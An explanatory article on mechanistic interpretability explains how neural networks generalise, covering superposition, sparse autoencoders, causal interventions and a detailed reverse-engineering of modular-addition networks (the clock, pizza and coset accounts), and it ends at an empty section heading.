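# Mechanistic explanations of how neural networks generalise to new inputs

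## What it means to explain generalisation by mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training runs the network on many examples and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A trained network's generalisation is its behaviour on inputs that were not among those examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside trained networks, and much of their work aims to explain generalisation in terms of those computations.

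Training examples alone do not explain how a network generalises. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 8 fits both "double the last number", which gives 16 next, and "add 2, then 4, then 6, and so on", which gives 14. Both rules fit the data equally well, so anyone who answers 16 is relying on a preference from somewhere else, perhaps for rules that are quick to state. A network is trained on far more data, and far more rules fit that data. Its preference among them comes from its architecture, starting weights and training procedure, and nobody has written that preference down.

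*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image classifiers that identify a fish by the fingers of the person holding it. A rule about fish and a rule about fingers give the same answers on photographs from the same source as the training set (in-distribution inputs). They give different answers on a photograph of a fish in open water, which is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it differs systematically from the training set. This kind of change between the inputs a network trained on and the inputs it gets in use is called distribution shift. It is useful here to say that a network "generalises" even when it gets new inputs wrong, although people often use the word only when it gets them right, because the finger rule needs explaining as much as the fish rule.

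### Two views of a trained network

One can treat a neural network as a device for automated induction, which takes in evidence and extends the pattern to new cases, without examining the steps in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as the classical view of machine learning, drawing on the philosopher Mel Andrews, and then argue against it. On this view, a user needs accurate predictions, and the reasons to expect them come from outside the predictor, from its past record and whatever the user knows about its training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such a predictor to an oracle, which gives prophecies without any reasons drawn from their subject matter.

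The black-box view is stronger than the comparison suggests. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that careful behavioural experiments can tell algorithms apart, because researchers can map odd behaviour in edge cases and look for the pattern of breakdown that a particular algorithm would produce. Asking for the fourth number, for example, shows whether someone is doubling or adding. But a behavioural record covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, so whoever tests the fish classifier must already suspect that it relies on fingers. If two rules agree on every recorded input, the record gives no reason to expect one rather than the other on the next input, and more data from the same source does not help.

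Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that understanding a network's behaviour requires knowing its internal mechanisms, a position they call the Explanatory View. Their argument starts from structure, which they define as compressibility. For example, an equation and a starting point can reproduce a long table of a pendulum's positions in far fewer bits. Training data inherit regularities like this from the world they come from. In their account, a network generalises to the extent that it learns or approximates those regularities, and it forms internal structure as it does so. Sharkey and colleagues treat a related hypothesis as fundamental to the whole field. They propose that generalisation arises from shared computation, in which a network uses the same internal steps for many different inputs.

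If that is right, an explanation can be correct or incorrect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the target the "ur-explanation", the ideal account of how the network computes its output from what it represents. They use it to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer also match those in the network. For example, two programs that sort a list by different methods produce the same outputs, so a description of the first is behaviourally faithful to the second but would mislead anyone trying to repair the second.

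The best objection to the Explanatory View is that nothing guarantees an explanation a person could follow. A network's weights and arithmetic already describe it completely at a low level, but reading them doesn't help most people understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, which is the weak form of what they call Explanatory Optimism, but they offer no argument that this is true. They add that interpretability may be a flawed project if networks depend heavily on "alien concepts", which have no human translation. They also grant that some networks memorise or rely on many unreliable heuristics, in which case the true explanation would be long and have little to do with general rules. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition. They compare it to an animal, which biologists explain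 through organs, cells or molecules depending on the question.

Two large research groups have since scaled back their ambitions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described how Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could work on directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported a similar move at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand networks fully towards safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though the team still lists basic research on how models generalise. These decisions are evidence about how hard a full explanation is to produce, more than about whether a network's internals determine its behaviour, which nobody disputes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims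 to Generalise*, respond directly to the pragmatic position, arguing that success on a practical test task is informative only if the method has found structure that still matters outside that task. A team that sets mechanism aside therefore still has to explain why its own tools would generalise.

Both sides accept that a network's behaviour on tested inputs is evidence of how it will behave on untested ones. They disagree about whether studying its internals improves those predictions enough to justify the effort.

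### What is inside a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have thousands of entries. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to.

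A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head scores the available positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a mixture of information from those positions, weighted accordingly, to the current position's stream. The MLP works on each position separately. It passes the vector through a wide row of simple units called neurons and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for each possible next token. Because heads and MLPs add their outputs to the stream, a researcher can isolate what one of them contributed on a given input and remove or replace it.

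A network's activations are the numbers that its neurons and vectors take on for a particular input. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as "this text is French". Features are often represented as directions in the space of possible activation vectors. (Researchers also use "feature" for the direction itself, which Williams and colleagues blame for some confusion.) Early studies found many neurons that did not seem to stand for a single feature. The best known is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

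The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions. The features interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as few are active at once. Any single neuron then helps represent many features, so its activity looks jumbled.

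A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that researchers train to separate the features mixed together in a network's activations. It turns an activation vector *a* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, then rebuilds the vector from the list. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in *f*, which pushes nearly all entries to zero. Each nonzero entry is a candidate feature. A transcoder has the same sparse design but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it approximates a step of computation instead of describing a state. Joshi and colleagues stress that many different sparse lists can score about equally well on such an objective, and a low error does not show that the network itself uses the features on the list.

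Some recent work suggests that neurons may not be jumbled after all. In an essay of October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, to ordinary faults in its architecture. Fixing them, without changing the model's size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in that layer from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. Cammarata argues that much of what looked like arbitrary mixing was a neuron coming to detect related things, as when one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata also estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, though the audits are preliminary and the figure depends on the threshold for "one job". The estimate is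 consistent with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. If these results hold up, researchers can explain a network in terms of its own neurons, without a second model such as a sparse autoencoder, but they would still need to test the explanation in the same way.

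A circuit is a small set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The components may be attention heads, neurons, or the features of an autoencoder or transcoder.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a quantity from a network's activations. If a probe on layer 10 can tell true statements from false ones, that information is present there, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no causal role.

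Researchers have to intervene on a network to learn whether it uses a component. Ablation removes or neutralises the component, and if the network's behaviour changes, the component mattered. The size of the change is harder to interpret. When an attention head is ablated, later components can partly compensate, to a degree that varies between inputs, so an important component may show only a weak effect. Ablation also doesn't show what the component was doing.

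An interchange intervention gives a more specific answer than ablation, which shows only whether the output changes. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds *x* and *y*, stores the sum at some internal location, and then adds *z*. On (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The experimenter runs it on (4, 5, 6) and records the activity at that location, which should encode 4 + 5 = 9, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) again and overwrites the location with the recorded activity. If the hypothesis is correct, the output is now 9 + 3 = 12. It would stay at 6 if the location did not affect the output, become 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the location held only *x*, and become 15 if it held the whole sum.

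A single swap is weak evidence. The algorithm "add *x* and *y*, then add *z*" is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on a variable in the algorithm has a matching intervention in the network with the same effect on the output. With inputs from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible triples and a million ordered pairs of triples, so a computer can test every swap. Language has too many possible inputs to list, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines this as the proportion of input pairs in a chosen dataset on which the network and the algorithm agree after the same swap. The variable need not occupy particular neurons. The same paper describes a procedure that freezes the network and searches for a small set of directions along which swaps give the algorithm's outputs. Because the search selects for agreement, a high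 score is stronger evidence when it is measured on pairs the search did not use.

Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to two networks that fit the same training data but performed differently on new examples. The task was to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, in artificial English full of "every", "no" and "not". The training set held just enough examples for a simple symbolic program to solve the rest. A model built on BERT, an early pretrained transformer, and an older recurrent model both scored above 99 per cent on the training examples, but on the test set the BERT model scored 88.5 per cent and the recurrent model 46.3. Interchange interventions revealed a difference in mechanism that was barely visible in the training scores. The BERT model partly followed the tree-shaped logic behind the dataset, while the recurrent model showed no such structure.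 This does not prove that the tree-shaped computation caused the better test score, because BERT had also been pretrained on a large amount of text and the recurrent model had not.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) later extended the theory in *Causal Abstraction* to features spread over overlapping sets of neurons. They also showed that ablation, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods fit within it. They worried about "just-so" stories, which are intelligible algorithms with no connection to what happens inside the network.

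Networks can also differ in how their confidence relates to their errors. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its actual rate of correct answers. When a well-calibrated model is 80 per cent confident, it is right about 80 per cent of the time. AUC-ROC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that assigns 70 per cent confidence to every answer, and gets 70 per cent of them right, has perfect calibration but an AUC-ROC of 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, like a student's about the capital of an unfamiliar country, and more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing predicted, such as the next roll of a fair die.

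### From an observation to an explanation

These tools make it easy to produce a striking result about a network's insides, but it is hard to say what such a result establishes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) draws on decades of similar trouble in neuroscience to set out the steps that are usually missing between a result and the conclusion drawn from it. Every result depends on the method of measurement. For example, activation patching, a family of methods that includes interchange interventions, can give different answers depending on the choice of corrupted input and score. The unit of explanation, whether neuron, feature or circuit, is also a hypothesis, since a method that looks for neurons will tend to return neurons. The paper also distinguishes information that is present in a network from information that the computation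 uses, and a component's relevance from its role.

In the adding network, ablating the location changes the answer whether it holds *x*, *x* + *y* or the full sum, so ablation shows that the location is relevant but not what role it plays. To establish the role, a researcher must state in advance what each hypothesis predicts and choose an intervention for which the predictions differ. Even when every part's role is known, their organisation remains open, including which parts depend on which and whether one can substitute for another. Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays constant across conditions. In some language models, the algorithm a circuit carries out has stayed fairly stable through training and across model sizes while the particular heads that implement it changed. An explanation based on the algorithm would therefore hold across more of these conditions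 than one based on specific heads.

Joshi and colleagues draw similar distinctions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a single case. Suppose a researcher finds activations in one layer that predict when a chatbot will refuse a request. This is an association. If changing those activations changes the refusal rate, the researcher has shown that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new ways of tricking the chatbot. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its experiments.

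Claims to explain generalisation can be held to increasingly difficult standards. The easiest is to reproduce the network's behaviour on known inputs. Both rules for 2, 4, 8 do that, and so would a lookup table. But matching a network's training answers doesn't show whether it has memorised them or learned to generalise. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer held-out ones correctly, while its training answers stay the same.

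An explanation passes a harder test when researchers use it to correctly predict what a network will do after they overwrite a particular internal quantity. This rules out explanations that are merely plausible and information that the network encodes but doesn't use. The explanation may still fail on inputs unlike those in the experiment, because the network may use a different mechanism for them. Joshi and colleagues cite a circuit that proved brittle under distribution shift, and model edits that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt.

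The remaining standard is that an explanation should let researchers predict a network's behaviour on new inputs before anyone runs the network on them, preferably on inputs where rival explanations disagree. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Prediction bears most directly on generalisation, but an explanation by mechanism also needs intervention, because a probe may forecast errors quite well through a mere correlation without explaining how they arise. If a network has few enough possible inputs, a researcher can check the predictions on every one.

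## Modular addition, a case reverse-engineered in full

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The task is to find c = (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 23, for example, 9 + 20 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 6. Inputs and answers are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, so the whole task fits in a table with p rows and p columns. Researchers train a small network on some cells and test it on the others. Because the correct rule is simple and a computer can check every input, the task has become a standard case for studying how networks generalise to pairs they have not seen.

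The network gets no hint that its inputs are numbers. Each is an arbitrary symbol with its own vector, which starts out random, so nothing in the input shows that 9 comes after 8. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network grokked, reaching nearly 100 per cent on the held-out pairs after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the finished weights how it was adding. (They also tracked the algorithm as it formed, and a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents grokking as the setting where researchers have done this most completely.)

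### The Fourier algorithm

The network places each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers sit side by side and go round the circle once. At frequency 5, consecutive numbers sit five places apart and go round five times. The network stores each position as the cosine and sine of its angle.

To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. With w = 2πk/p, the first coordinate of the sum comes from the trigonometric identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar identity gives the second. An angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero, just as the sum does when it reaches p, so the network needs no separate step for the wrap-around. It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). For the right answer, a + b and c differ by a multiple of p, so the angle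 is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible. The network does this on a few circles with different frequencies, adds up the scores, and picks the candidate with the highest total. Nanda and colleagues call this Fourier multiplication, after the Fourier transform, which splits a repeating pattern into waves of different frequencies.

This example uses p = 23, a = 9 and b = 20, with circles at frequencies 1, 5 and 9. On the frequency-1 circle, neighbouring numbers are about 15.65 degrees apart, so 9 is at 140.9 degrees and 20 is at 313.0. The sum is 453.9 degrees, or 93.9 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 6. On the frequency-5 circle, 9 is at place 45, which wraps to 22, and 20 is at place 100, which wraps to 8. Adding 22 and 8 gives 30, which wraps to 7. The number 6 is also at place 7, because 5 × 6 = 30. The frequency-9 circle works the same way.

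The right answer, 6, therefore scores 1 on every circle and 3 in total. Its neighbour 7 scores 0.96 at frequency 1, where it sits right beside 6, but only 0.20 and −0.78 on the other two circles, for a total of about 0.39. The closest rivals are 1 and 11, with about 2.02 each. The margin depends on how many circles the network uses:

| Frequencies used | Score of 6 | Closest rivals | Their score | Margin |
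|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 and 7 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 5 | 2 | 5 and 7 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 1, 5 and 9 | 3 | 1 and 11 | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| all eleven | 11 | every other number | −0.5 | 11.5 |

There are only eleven distinct frequencies because k and 23 − k give the same cosines. The gap between 6 and a wrong answer c is the sum, over the frequencies in use, of 1 − cos(w(6 − c)). Since 23 is prime, every term in that sum is positive, so each added frequency widens the gap to every wrong answer, though by different amounts. The gaps to 1 and 11 stay small because those numbers are right next to 6 on the frequency-9 circle.

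The same thing happens in the real network. With p = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of p. Suppose a network has m frequencies picked at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every rival by more than δm if

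m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving a margin above a tenth of the maximum score. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies. Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, used three or four each, and the frequencies differed between networks.

### Why held-out pairs come out right

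The score cos(w(a + b − c)) depends on a and b only through their sum, so the pair (9, 20) gets exactly the same 23 scores as (2, 4) or (0, 6). A network that adds in this way cannot get (2, 4) right and (9, 20) wrong, whichever of them it trained on. Pairs with different sums get the same row of scores, shifted so that the peak falls on a different answer. A lookup table has no such link between its cells, so filling in one doesn't help to fill in another. This is a clear example of the shared computation that Sharkey and colleagues suggest as the source of generalisation.

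The argument is about the algorithm, so it applies to the network only to the extent that the network implements that algorithm. Nanda and colleagues offered several kinds of evidence that it does.

They started with the weights. A Fourier transform of the vectors for the 113 symbols had sizeable components at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that converts neuron activity into answer scores contained the same five. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduced that matrix with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its size. Along those directions, the neurons' activity closely matched the cosine and sine of the summed angle, as the algorithm requires.

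The formula also fits the outputs. The network produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, about 1.4 million numbers in all, and a sum of five cosines with five adjustable weights accounts for 95 per cent of their variance. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss (the error measure used in training) on held-out pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5 per cent of the variance looks like noise.

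Ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. A memorised table would be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should do little damage. But when Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

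Other tests replaced part of the network with what it should compute under the proposed algorithm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in one frequency closely matched the neuron's activity. Replacing the activity of all 433 with these formulas at once raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. The test did not replace the other 79 neurons, so the paper's claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm is slightly overstated at the level of single neurons.

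### How noisy neurons add up to a clean answer

None of this explains how individual neurons, each tied to one frequency, produce such clean totals. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this for a simpler network with no attention, using p = 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron has an input weight for every number and an output weight for every candidate answer. It adds the input weights for a and b and applies a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. It then multiplies the result by each candidate's output weight and adds the product to that candidate's score.

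After training, each neuron's input weights traced a cosine wave at a single frequency, shifted along by some angle φ, called its phase. Its output weights traced a wave at the same frequency with exactly twice the phase, 2φ. The reason for the doubling is easiest to see if the neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. The two input weights add up to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

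Squaring a cosine doubles the angle inside it, so the right-hand side now yields a wave in w(a + b) + 2φ. Multiplying this by an output wave in wc + 2φ produces the term cos(w(a + b − c)), in which the phases cancel. This is the score the algorithm needs. With any other output phase, the peak would not be at the right answer.

The multiplication also leaves some debris. Up to a constant, one neuron's contribution to the score of c is

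cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the brackets is useful, and the second is twice as large, so a single neuron's highest score can easily fall on a wrong answer.

He and colleagues found that the neurons make up for this collectively. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, which the paper calls phase symmetry. The two unwanted terms contain φ, so they point in different directions for different neurons and cancel when summed. The useful term doesn't contain φ, so it adds up. He and colleagues describe this as majority voting in which the individual neurons' biases cancel out.

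The factor in front of the brackets can still be close to zero for a given pair, and a neuron then contributes almost nothing for that pair. Frequency diversification compensates for this. The 512 neurons cover all eleven frequencies, so a pair whose factor is close to zero at one frequency has a larger factor at others.

Adding everything up, He and colleagues proved that the score of c is proportional to

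−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b],

where each bracket equals 1 if the equation holds mod p and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect indicator function would pick out the right answer and treat all the others alike. He and colleagues call this one a "flawed indicator function" because it has two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, left over from the factor in front of the brackets. For 9 and 20, the right answer 6 scores 10.5. The false peaks are at 18 and 17, with 4.75 each, and the other twenty numbers score −1. The network turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so once its weights are large enough nearly all the probability goes to 6.

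The proof assumes neurons that square their input and phases that balance exactly, and trained networks have neither. An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the first assumption does little harm. They trained a network with ReLU, then replaced the ReLU with other functions at test time. With |x|, x² or x⁴ the network still answered every pair correctly, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance for 23 possible answers. A ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x part cancels across evenly spread phases, so the network was relying on the |x| part. However, He and colleagues trained most of these networks on the full table, so the result explains how a finished network adds. They held pairs out only in a separate experiment, where a network trained on 75 per cent of the table also grokked.

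These networks used every available frequency, while those of Nanda and colleagues used five. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one layer of neurons and no trainable vectors for their inputs use all the frequencies, and that adding such vectors or a second layer of neurons reduces the number to a handful, though the researchers could not explain why.

### Clock or pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether other networks trained on the same task would learn the same algorithm. They named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock and reported a second, the pizza. Both place numbers on circles. The clock adds angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The pizza takes the midpoint of the two inputs' points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line, or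 which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint falls in. It can do that with an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The pizza's score for c on one circle is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are.

That factor matters for 9 and 20. On the frequency-1 circle they are 11 places apart out of 23, almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the factor is 0.07. At frequencies 5 and 9 it is 0.33 and 0.58. The answer 6 still scores highest on every circle and overall, but its margin over 1 and 11 falls from 0.98 in the clock to 0.12 in the pizza. The pizza therefore gets held-out pairs right for much the same reason as the clock, but by a smaller margin on some of them.

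Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they fixed to be uniform, both with p = 59. In the uniform network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, and the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the outputs from a single circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. Distance mattered much less in the ordinary network. As they varied the strength of attention between these two settings, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. But only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular representations. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

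Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and pizza networks differ in this way. They examined what the neurons receive from the attention layer in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a clock, these inputs should be points on the rim of a circle, at the summed angle. In both networks the points instead filled a disc, as they would if attention had added the two positions. Two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

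If the same is true of Nanda and colleagues' network, then its neurons do much of the multiplying that the original account attributed to attention. This would correct the explanation of the best-understood case in the field, but it would leave in place the circles, the frequencies and the form of the final score, which explain the held-out answers. The two published networks would still differ even if they share a disc, since Zhong and colleagues found that one depends far more on the distance between inputs.

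### Rival readings of group multiplication

A sharper disagreement arose over permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. Applying one permutation after another gives a third, so permutations have a multiplication table, and a network can learn the whole table from some of its cells. Permutations and modular addition are both groups, which are systems with this kind of table that obey a few rules. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks solve all such tasks by a generalisation of adding angles. As McCracken and colleagues summarise it, the network treats each element of the group as a linear operator, in effect a matrix, and composes the operators.

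Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up for lists of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorts permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all the rearrangements that put item 5 first". To test whether two rearrangements combined put item 5 first, a neuron compares the place where the first rearrangement puts item 5 with the place from which the second moves an item to the front. The combination puts item 5 first exactly when those two places are the same. The neuron gives each of the five places a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, for one rearrangement and the opposite number for the other, so the two cancel when the places match. Its ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. There are 25 such tests,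 one for each item and position, and together their results identify any of the 120 permutations of five items.

Both teams studied networks that had learned the task perfectly, so accuracy could not show which team's explanation was right. Stander and colleagues supported their explanation with interventions modelled on the work of Geiger and colleagues, and needed a lengthy comparison to work out why the two explanations differed. They concluded that even for a task this simple it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

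McCracken and colleagues tried to unify all these accounts using the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number between 0 and 90 must be 10 if it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset (3, 10, 17 and so on for the first), and only one number is in both. A prime modulus cannot be split into smaller factors like this. But a neuron with a wave-shaped response is active for a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. On their account, networks find the answer by intersecting several approximate cosets, one or more for each frequency.

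McCracken and colleagues supported this by replacing neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, which usually left accuracy at 100 per cent. They also trained networks on addition mod 66, which does have exact cosets because 66 = 2 × 3 × 11, and found a preference for the frequencies that produce them. A common pattern therefore seems to exist. It covers clocks, pizzas and permutations partly because it leaves out how a neuron comes to have its wave-shaped response. This makes it too general to predict, as the pizza formula does, that 9 and 20 are a risky pair at frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues only conjecture that other mathematical groups will fit the pattern.

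### Many explanations for one network

These disputes raise the question of whether a network must have only one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. An explanation had to state which logic gates the network uses and where it computes them.

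They searched in two ways. The first search looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, then for logic gates that matched the neurons in each part. It found 85 circuits that made no errors, averaging about 536 consistent interpretations each. The second began with a candidate algorithm and looked for places in the network that matched its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to map them onto the network.

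As the networks' layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm search. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

XOR is an extreme case, because two binary inputs have only four combinations and a great many gates agree on all four (though the experiments also added some noise to the inputs). When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to about four. Modular addition has thousands of input pairs, and the Fourier account specifies a numerical value for most neurons on each of them, which should leave far fewer alternatives that fit. But the clock and pizza dispute shows that modular addition can also have competing explanations, and Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working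 circuits in only the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

Méloux and colleagues themselves set out one reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network, and several explanations can do that. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results.

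The reply works for generalisation as long as the surviving explanations give the same answers for the inputs in question. Every perfect explanation of the XOR network does so on all its inputs, so the choice among them doesn't affect predictions there. The clock and pizza explanations also give the same answers for the whole table, but they make different predictions about a damaged network. Zhong and colleagues tested these predictions by cutting their networks down to one circle. The uniform-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for inputs at certain distances from each other, as the pizza explanation predicts, while distance made no difference to the ordinary network. Which of two equally accurate explanations is right can therefore matter a great deal for predicting when a network will fail.

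### From an explanation to a guarantee

Compact proofs offer a way to grade explanations without first deciding which one is true. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. The longest such proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the correct answers, which requires no understanding of how the network works. An explanation shortens the proof by showing that many inputs must come out the same way. The proof assumes the worst case for any part of the network left unexplained, so a poor explanation makes the guarantee weaker but never false.

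The task was to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which allows about 16.8 million inputs. The 151 small transformers trained on it, each with a single attention head, averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. The head copies whatever it attends to, and the weight it gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up. Running a network on every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that separated the network into its main paths, and used the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters, took about 2²⁵, roughly four million times fewer. It guaranteed 95.3 per cent accuracy on average. Using more of the explanation reduced the count to about 2²¹ operations, but the guarantee fell to 70.2 per cent.

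The lost percentage points measure how much of the network the explanation missed. Gross and colleagues trace much of the loss to small errors with no visible structure. In practice such errors mostly cancel, but without any information about them, a proof has to cover the case where they all add up, and this worst-case total grows quickly as the errors pass through more components. This is a serious obstacle for larger networks, which have far more components.

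The method applies to any explanation of a mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, since an explanation scores well only if it gives a tight bound from a short proof. It also cites related later work, including a 2024 study of group-multiplication networks by Wu and colleagues. For modular addition, a guarantee adds little because a computer can check all 12,769 pairs. Compact proofs are more useful for tasks with too many inputs to check, although someone still has to specify which inputs the guarantee covers.

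### The edge of the table

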